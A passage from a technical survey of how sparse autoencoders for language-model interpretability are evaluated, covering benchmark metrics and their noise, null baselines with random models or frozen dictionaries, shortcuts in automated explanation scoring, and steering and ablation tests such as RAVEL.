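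$A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If the biased classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 72% and the unbiased classifier's is 90%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

TPP uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers delete the latents that matter most for one class, then subtract the other classifiers' average drop in accuracy from the drop for the intended one. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for doctors and by an average of 5 for the other professions, the score is 0.15.

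Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs. Their most interesting result concerned Matryoshka SAEs, which nest several dictionaries inside one another. In one version, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 8,192, then all 32,768. When the smallest dictionary is used alone, no later, more specific latent is available to cover a general latent's exceptions, which ought to reduce absorption.

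Matryoshka SAEs did worse on the older measure, reconstruction accuracy, than two simpler designs with the same number of active latents. With 40 to 200 active latents per token, they did best on the newer tests (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), but they often lost that lead with more than 200. If the newer tests are valid, a researcher who had looked only at reconstruction would have discarded a design that was better at separating concepts.

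### The smallest difference worth believing

Chanin, who helped implement the absorption test in *SAEBench*, later audited six of the suite's metrics. One was an expanded version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the results was measurement noise.

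| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question. If someone tests two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before noise is an unlikely explanation? Each score has variance $\sigma^2$, so the difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, the usual 95% threshold would be $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. But Chanin had to estimate it from five runs, and a standard deviation estimated from so few runs could easily be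 too low. The correct multiplier comes from the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776\times 1.414\times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP, $s$ is 0.021, so the threshold is about 0.083. The SAE's average score was 0.094, so a rival tested once would have to score nearly twice as high before anyone should believe it was better.

Repeating the test lowers the threshold, which becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$ with $S$ runs of each SAE. Five runs each would lower it to about $1.46s$, or 0.031 for TPP. The paper gives a multiplier of about 1.0 for five runs, but this doesn't follow from its formula. The threshold is valid only for one comparison chosen in advance. Comparing all six pairs of four SAEs raises the probability that at least one pair exceeds it by chance to well above 5%.

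Automated interpretability scores were far more repeatable in Chanin's study than in van der Ben and colleagues'. The results are compatible because Chanin's figure is an average over 1,000 latents from a test much like detection, and the average detection score was also stable across draws in the other study. A researcher can trust such an average to within a couple of hundredths and still have little idea which latents deserve the high scores. Chanin also kept the text collection, explainer and judge the same, so a gap between two papers that differ in those choices would have to be larger than 0.016 to indicate a real difference.

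### Scores that fall as training continues

The threshold of 0.083 accounts for noise in the test but not for random variation between training runs. To study this variation, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each and tested them repeatedly during training. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used.

For most metrics, the variant made little difference compared with the training seed and the moment of testing. It accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were two versions of expanded sparse probing and one RAVEL score. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won for each seed. About 38% of scores would show this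 pattern if the winners were random, so the variance shares are better evidence.

Chanin also followed four SAEs of more varied designs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. A sensible measure of quality should generally rise as an SAE trains, and reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretability did. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs, which would imply that training made them worse. With ten deleted, TPP rose, but SCR fell for two of the four.

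Training might really make some things worse. For example, an SAE could become better at reconstruction but also show more feature absorption, and its score on a good test of whether concepts are separate should then fall. Nobody can rule this out on a real model, because the right answer is unknown.

### Grading against a known dictionary

Chanin therefore turned to his artificial activations, which come from SynthSAEBench, a generator he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Each of its features has a known direction. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. This imitates concepts such as "animal" and its children "dog" and "cat". Some features are common and most are rare, as in real text.

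Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and graded them in two ways. One grade compares directions. A program pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{\pi(j)}$, chosen to make the overall match as close as possible, and averages the similarity over the $n$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\cos(w_j,\,d_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

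A perfect dictionary gets 1. The other grade, F1, combines precision and recall to measure whether each latent fires when, and only when, its feature is present. Chanin accepted a metric if it followed either grade.

Sparse probing passed, with scores that had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with MCC for concepts that the SAEs had room to represent. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. When the classifier could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

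TPP failed. With ten deletions, its correlation was −0.03 with MCC and −0.69 with F1. Each SAE had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin could also run the test on rarer features that the SAEs had no room for. A good metric should not correlate with quality on those features, but TPP's correlation with MCC was higher on them (0.42) than on the features it was meant to measure.

SCR did better with ten deletions, where the correlation was 0.65. But Chanin had also built a perfect SAE by copying in the true directions and activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deletions the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. The result also depended on incidental settings. In a single run that included the control SAEs, raising the batch size used to train the classifier from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54.

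A likely reason is that both tests delete a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary may need only one or two latents to represent gender, so the test also deletes many others, including some that the classifier needs to recognise professions. An SAE that spreads gender across dozens of latents loses less useful information from the same number of deletions. The best number to delete therefore depends on the SAE, and a fixed number can favour the worse SAE. Chanin doesn't establish this mechanism, but it is consistent with SCR getting worse as the number of deletions rose. TPP also works poorly when few latents are deleted, because its scores are then close to zero and mostly noise.

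SCR's failure with the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against it than its decline during training, because the right answer is known. However, the failure occurred on artificial data, and SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across small sets of SAEs trained on three other versions of those data. A metric whose validity depends that much on the data is not safe to use on a real model, where nobody knows which version applies. Chanin recommends against both SCR and TPP.

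This only partly weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because just two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. Of the other three measurements, sparse probing has now passed a validity test. The RAVEL score that Chanin favours gives consistent results when repeated, but it needs a real language model, so he couldn't check it against known features. He did not audit the absorption test, which is meant to diagnose one fault.

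### Why metrics disagree about similar dictionaries

In Chanin's two sets of trained SAEs, the rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. Noise alone could produce this contrast. Suppose two valid metrics each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If SAE A is truly better than SAE B by 0.10 on both metrics, each metric will almost always rank A first. If A is better by only 0.01, each metric ranks A first about 64% of the time, and the two metrics agree only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

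The low figure therefore doesn't prove that the metrics measure different things. It is also imprecise because each correlation compares rankings of just four SAEs. Even two versions of sparse probing, one using a single latent and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar SAEs.

### What several metrics can repair

Karvonen and colleagues recommend a range of metrics because each one misses something. In his audit, Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled its output directions, so that each latent still fired on the same texts but wrote the wrong direction into the reconstruction. Using such an SAE to change a model would produce nonsense. Yet its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and the results of both versions of sparse probing didn't change, because these tests depend only on when latents fire. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so a researcher who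 used it alongside sparse probing would have caught the fault.

The example also shows why it is a mistake to count how many metrics agree. The broken SAE scored as high as the original on three tests, all of which failed to detect the same fault. Adding a fourth test of the same kind would have made the result look more secure without adding information. SCR and TPP did detect the shuffling, so a metric can detect a gross fault and still be useless for ranking working SAEs.

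Averaging over metrics reduces noise when their errors are independent, but it doesn't correct a metric that ranks worse methods above better ones. An average that includes SCR with 500 deletions will tend to penalise better dictionaries. Using many metrics also makes each method more likely to score best on at least one, so researchers should choose the metrics before they see the results, and report those on which their method does worse.

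Repeating measurements with more seeds won't resolve every disagreement between metrics. Among Chanin's four Matryoshka variants, the one with a single nested size per training step had the lowest reconstruction error for all three seeds, but the one with two scored best on expanded sparse probing with five latents, also for all three seeds. If these results hold with more seeds, the first variant reconstructs activations better, the second gives concepts clearer latents, and the choice between them depends on what the SAE is for.

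## Baselines that should score badly

Chanin's shuffled SAE kept its automated interpretability score even though it wrote the wrong directions into its reconstruction. A null baseline makes this kind of test routine. Researchers build something that lacks the property a score is supposed to detect, then check whether it scores badly. If it scores as well as the real version, a high score is not evidence that the real version has that property.

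*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

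How much a high score should persuade anyone depends on how often a null baseline gets one too:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{null}\mid\text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{null})}\times\frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{null})}$$

Suppose 90% of good dictionaries reach a certain score. If only 10% of null dictionaries reach it, someone who began with even odds should end up 90% confident that a dictionary with that score is good. If 80% of null dictionaries reach it, that person should be only 53% confident.

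*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) was an early use of this check on image classifiers. It replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image gave the same explanations no matter how much of the network was random, so they could hardly have depended on what the network had learned.

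A null baseline doesn't have to score zero. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an image network with random weights still carries some information about its input. With one trained layer on top, it can reach 4% accuracy on a task with 1,000 classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. Evaluators also need to know exactly what the baseline lacks, because a baseline that can still learn part of the task may deserve part of the score.

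### Dictionaries for models that never learned

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each SAE on the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. They compared the ordinary trained model with four altered versions:

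| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Drew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained input vector for each token and the trained output layer |
| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared |

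Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 latents from each SAE and to judge the explanations by fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens fit an explanation. For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores could separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of their smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models got larger.

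The control helps to explain this. In a random model, the word "trainers" always starts with the same input vector, and the random layers always apply the same function to it. Its occurrences therefore stay recognisable in later layers, and an SAE can give them a latent. "Fires on 'trainers'" is among the easiest explanations to write or check. In the control, "trainers" has no consistent vector, so the SAE can't learn a latent for it.

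Some simple algebra shows how random weights can preserve structure. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $h = Dz + \epsilon$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wh = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

The strengths $z$ are as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed. A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random MLPs. The outputs were fairly easy to rewrite sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which suggests that random networks may also create some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more in transformers.

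To see how the latents differed, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$, counted over its top examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the latents there track more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

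In the largest random models, latents with higher entropy tended to score worse. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. The average score doesn't show this difference. A fairer comparison would first match latents by entropy, so that a latent for economic development isn't compared with one for "trainers".

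Even for easy latents, the explanations weren't always good. In the examples that Heap and colleagues print for one random latent, the active token is always "Stark", but the explanation describes people or entities with authority over something. So the random models' scores don't prove that their latents had accurate descriptions.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* replied that single-token latents probably explain the similar scores, and that SAEs on trained models also find things that a random model lacks. Heap and colleagues agree that trained models have more complex latents. They also accept that an SAE may be describing a random model correctly, because even a random model keeps track of tokens. Their result doesn't invalidate the scores as a test of whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires,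 but it shows that a high average isn't enough to establish whether the latent reflects something the model learned.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) changed the dictionary instead of the model. It first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features chosen from 3,200, and each feature had a random direction in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and used 20 at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

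In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK (a fixed number of latents for each input) | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK (a fixed average number over a batch) | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | almost none | 7–9% |
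| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The contrast between 71% and 7–9% looks alarming, but a few common features can account for much of the variance. When frequencies are spread evenly on a log scale over 4.3 powers of ten, the most common fraction $q$ of features accounts for about

$$1-10^{-4.3q}$$

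of all feature activations. The top 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of them. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, so they missed most features but captured more than half of the activity.

The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence, because no small group of features dominates. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions, even when the data perfectly fit the assumptions behind SAEs.

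It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but their data are unusually crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so reading a feature along its own direction picks up interference of about $0.1\sqrt{19}$, or 0.44, from the other 19 active features, compared with a signal of about 1 from the feature itself. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives interference of about 0.26. However, Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ordering on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench data, where TopK's average best cosine was 0.64 to 0.83 and the other designs' was 0.31 to 0.50.

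### Random dictionaries on real models

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, restricting what some of the SAEs could learn. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder contains the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

- The frozen decoder keeps random output directions throughout training, but its encoder learns.
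- The frozen encoder keeps random directions for reading the activations, but learns its thresholds and output directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random output directions and can move each one as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. Its encoder also learns.

The paper's main comparison is between the best results of these baselines and those of a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table also shows which baseline produced each result and how the strictly frozen baselines scored.

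| Measure | Trained | Reported baseline | Which baseline | Strictly frozen baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen | 0.43–0.57 (decoder), 0.11–0.48 (encoder) |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen | About 30% of latents above 0.7 (encoder) |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder | 0.67–0.69 (decoder), 0.61–0.64 (encoder) |
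| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen | 0.55–0.56 (decoder), 0.40–0.64 (encoder) |

The ranges cover random directions drawn either uniformly or to match the spread of real activations. The interpretability scores come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE. The soft-frozen figure is 0.88 in the paper's text.

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen SAE, which did well on interpretability and editing, scored only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder did well on probing but much worse on editing and reconstruction.

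Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant, using three seeds each. It was significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.

The editing results should also be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing. RAVEL averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone. An edit that does nothing fails completely at the first and succeeds completely at the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B had an explained variance of zero and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527.

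On Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing, so it means little that the frozen ones came close. The comparison is more useful on layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5. The frozen decoders kept about a quarter of that margin, and the better of the two frozen encoders kept about two thirds.

### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

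The soft-frozen results carry most of the argument, so it matters how frozen those SAEs really were. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point. But if $d_0$ is the starting direction, the SAE can move to

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$, and training can choose it freely. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. If a feature's direction has a cosine of $c$ with $d_0$, the latent can reach a cosine with it of

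$$0.8c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

For $c = 0.02$ this is about 0.62, roughly 30 times the typical value for a random direction. The nearest of the SAE's 73,728 latents will start with a cosine of about 0.09, which lets it reach 0.67, still far from a perfect match.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent can match an arbitrary feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the SAE must do well by combining nearly random directions. The calculation is right about exact matches, but it doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.67. Adding several latents together can also partly cancel their random parts.

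They repeated the experiment with tighter limits, which is a good test of whether the free component matters. All rows below use the same SAE design, layer and type of random start.

| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest free component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
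| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores changed little between 0.80 and 0.95. But even at 0.95, the free component is about 15 times the typical cosine between random directions. When they removed it entirely, explained variance fell from 0.69 to 0.43 and the editing score fell from 0.68 to 0.56. A small amount of learning in the output directions seems to account for much of the performance.

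Probing didn't follow this pattern, and the encoder may explain why. Chanin's shuffled SAE showed that probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have encoders trained on 500 million tokens, so their high scores on these tests come from SAEs that did learn something.

The frozen encoder is the better null for those tests. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its best probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Both metrics distinguished learned firing patterns from random ones, though a probing score of 0.64 is high for a random pattern.

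Part of that 0.64 is probably luck, because probing uses labelled texts to pick the best of 73,728 latents, and with so many, some will separate the classes by chance. A random direction with a high threshold can also pick out similar texts, because they tend to have similar activations.

Korznikov and colleagues give another reason to think trained SAEs barely learn their directions. After 10% of its training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while its output directions were still near their starting points. They call this lazy training. But a snapshot from early in training is weak evidence about the finished dictionary, because directions can keep improving after reconstruction has levelled off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared the directions of SAEs trained from different seeds. When reconstruction levelled off, the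 directions matched across seeds no better than those of random dictionaries. With much more training, the match rose to 2.4 times the random level in a small model trained on arithmetic, and to more than 4 times in Pythia 410M.

The baselines do support a narrower criticism, that the editing and interpretability tests can't show that an SAE has found a feature's direction accurately. Soft-frozen SAEs equalled the trained one on editing and nearly equalled it on interpretability, even though a soft-frozen latent can't match most directions more closely than about 0.67. Probing can't show that a direction is accurate either, since random output directions scored 0.69. This matters to anyone who wants to add a latent's direction to the model's activations, though it may not matter to someone who only wants latents that fire on recognisable texts.

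Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing the results on each metric separately. This is good advice as long as researchers choose the baseline that freezes what the metric measures.

### Scoring an explanation without reading it

Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues removed learning from the model or the dictionary, whereas *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) removed the explanation. If a simple rule can answer the test questions without the explanation, a high score may not depend on it.

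Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 randomly chosen latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. The runs are stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of neurons and latents. Each run gave the judge passages where the latent fired, with the active tokens marked, and passages where it did not fire, with other tokens marked. Most activating passages were 17 tokens long and cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth token.

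A rule that said yes whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had done the scoring averaged 0.838. Chen found similar shortcuts elsewhere:

| Test items | What the rule looks at | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small latents, fuzzing | Whether the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small latents, fuzzing | How many tokens are marked | 0.969 | 0.838 |
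| Gemma 2 2B latents, fuzzing | How many tokens are marked | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation | Whether the text is one of the first five in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row uses OpenAI's 2023 data and gives correlations instead of accuracies. The data file lists each neuron's five most activating texts first. GPT-4 never saw that order, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, so this row shows only how much knowing which texts contain the activity can raise a score.

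The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the program's code, because Neuronpedia kept the passages, activations and verdicts but not the marks. The stored activations determine the marks in activating passages, but only the number of marks in silent passages. The positions of those marks depend on a random seed that Chen had to infer. With that seed, those marks almost never fall on the centre.

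If the positions were random instead, the centre rule would have a balanced accuracy of 0.880. Silent passages have 3.6 marks on average, so the centre would be marked in about 3.6/17, or 21%, of them. The rule would therefore reject 79% of silent passages, while accepting about 97% of activating ones. It would have beaten the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on the seed, so its 0.969 is the safer figure. That rule works because the program marked about twice as many tokens in silent passages as in activating ones.

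Chen also gives a limit on how well any rule of this kind can do:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV is the largest difference between activating and silent passages in how often their marks have some property. If the centre is marked in 97% of activating passages and 1% of silent ones, a rule that uses only the marks can reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.98. If researchers copy each silent passage's marks from a random activating passage, TV is zero on average and the marks alone don't help tell the two groups apart. Chen derived this fix but didn't build a test that uses it.

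EleutherAI's current program has a different version of the problem. It always marks the same position in passages that don't activate the latent, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. It also reuses a random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each latent.

### Whether the shortcut changed the results

A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that the language-model judges used it. They scored below the rule, so they weren't following it consistently. In a smaller set of 50 latents, the centre rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items per judge, and each judge usually got those right. But latents that were easy for the counting rule also tended to be easier for the judges, so Chen leaves open whether the judges used the number of marks.

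A more practical concern is whether the shortcut changes which latents look best. Chen planned a test of this in advance, using simulation scores for 49 latents. The comparison texts were natural passages cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The rankings on the stored and natural passages correlated at 0.73. The stored ranking correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with the score a latent would get from the centre position alone. By the rule Chen had set, the test didn't show that the shortcut had changed the ranking.

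This does not show that the ranking was sound. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, it detected the shortcut reliably only once the shortcut made up about 70% of the mixture, so it could have missed a smaller distortion. The average score did fall, from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the natural ones, but the natural passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text.

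A judge trained on such data may be more likely to score well without using the explanations. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages and explanations to predict which tokens would activate a latent, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% of the original score. Much of the original score therefore didn't depend on the explanations.

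Shuffling the explanations gives a more direct check. The judge scores the same texts but receives the explanation of a different latent. If it is using the explanation, its score should drop sharply. On the natural passages, the average correlation fell from 0.331 with the right explanations to 0.013 with shuffled ones. No single guess about where latents fire, applied to every latent, scored above 0.015. This is good evidence that the simulation scores on those passages depended on the explanations, but it doesn't show how much the stored fuzzing scores did.

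The judge in that experiment was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a set of permitted answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI doesn't disclose Jev's design or training data, so other researchers can't check why it did well. Chen declares no affiliation with the company or funding from it. Two open models of the same kind failed to beat their shuffled controls, but Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The control therefore doesn't depend on a commercial product, and it needs only one more scoring run.

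## Steering and ablating features

Changing a latent is a harder test of its label than predicting when it fires. If the label is right, raising the latent should bring out the matching behaviour, removing it should suppress that behaviour, and the model's other behaviour should stay much the same.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, change a latent by setting its strength to a chosen value $\alpha$, decoding the result, and adding back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. For latent $i$ with direction $d_i$ and original strength $f_i(x)$, the new activation works out as

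$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

so the activation moves only along the latent's own direction. Setting $\alpha$ to zero ablates the latent, and setting it high steers the model towards the concept. Ablation shows whether the model relies on the latent in texts where it is active, and has no effect elsewhere. Steering shows whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, even in texts where the latent would have been silent.

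### Changing a city's country but not its language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, designed a test with known right answers for both the intended change and the side effects. Suppose someone claims to have found the feature that represents a city's country in Llama 2 7B. To test the claim on Paris:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature's value at the last token of the city's name.
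2. Ask the model which country Paris is in, but replace the feature's value at "Paris" with the one from Tokyo. The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Make the same replacement while asking what language people in Paris speak. The answer should still be French.

The inserted value comes from a real run, so the feature does take that value in practice, whereas a steering strength may be far outside the feature's normal range.

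The cause score is the share of country questions on which the answer changes to the other city's country. The isolation score is the share of other questions on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The disentanglement score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

If the country changes 80% of the time and the language stays the same 60% of the time, the score for this pair is 70%. The full test for cities also covers continent, latitude, longitude and time zone.

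The table gives results for cities not used in training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a group of directions by training directly on the replacement task. Its multi-task version is also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged.

| Feature and method | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, SAE | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Country, DAS | 84% | 30% | 57% |
| Country, multi-task DAS | 66% | 83% | 74% |
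| Language, SAE | 5% | 92% | 48% |
| Language, DAS | 74% | 36% | 55% |
| Language, multi-task DAS | 52% | 86% | 69% |

Editing the SAE's latents for language preserved nearly everything else because the edits had almost no effect. The SAE scored 48.6% on average across cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Llama answered about 95% of the questions correctly before any intervention, so an edit with no effect would have scored roughly 48%.

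This is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The SAE was small, and the researchers picked its latents by how well they predicted an attribute, without checking whether they controlled it. Some later SAEs scored much higher on a version of this test, though partly frozen dictionaries did as well. DAS also had the advantage of being trained on the task itself. Still, the multi-task version of DAS shows that Llama's activations allow much more separation than the SAE achieved.

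Country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate for all five methods that trained on labelled examples. Part of the reason may be that the model derives a city's language from its country. If so, a successful change of country should change the language too, but the isolation score counts that as an error. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs, and treat this as evidence of how the model organises knowledge. Isolation also varied by layer, rising for the country feature from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a poor result at one layer doesn't show that the model never separates the attributes.

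### Success and coherence in open-ended text

Most things people want to steer have no single right answer, so *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses an intervention success rate, the share of outputs in which the intended concept appears after researchers raise its feature. The paper tests ten simple topics, including coffee, chess, snow and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke. An intervention succeeds if the topic word appears in the next 30 tokens.

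Strong enough steering can make a model produce the target word almost every time, but the text becomes incoherent. One output at high strength was mostly the word "yoga" repeated. Bhalla and colleagues therefore plotted how often steering produced the target word against coherence, meaning whether the text was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored coherence, and its scores had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with blind human ratings of 100 outputs per model.

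The researchers compared SAEs with linear probes, steering vectors and two lens methods. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix, as if no layers remained, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction to the activation. To intervene, they raised the score for a word such as "yoga" above all the others, then converted the scores back into an activation.

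The lens methods did best in most comparisons across the four models. When coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed larger edits and did more damage to reach the same success rate. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

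This test suits the lens methods unusually well because it counts words, and those methods change word scores. The lens methods could not be used for a concept with no matching token, such as writing in French. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues, unlike Jørgensen and Hansen, did not add the reconstruction error back. Even an SAE edit that changed no latent would have altered the activation, so some of the lost coherence may come from poor reconstruction rather than from the change to the latent.

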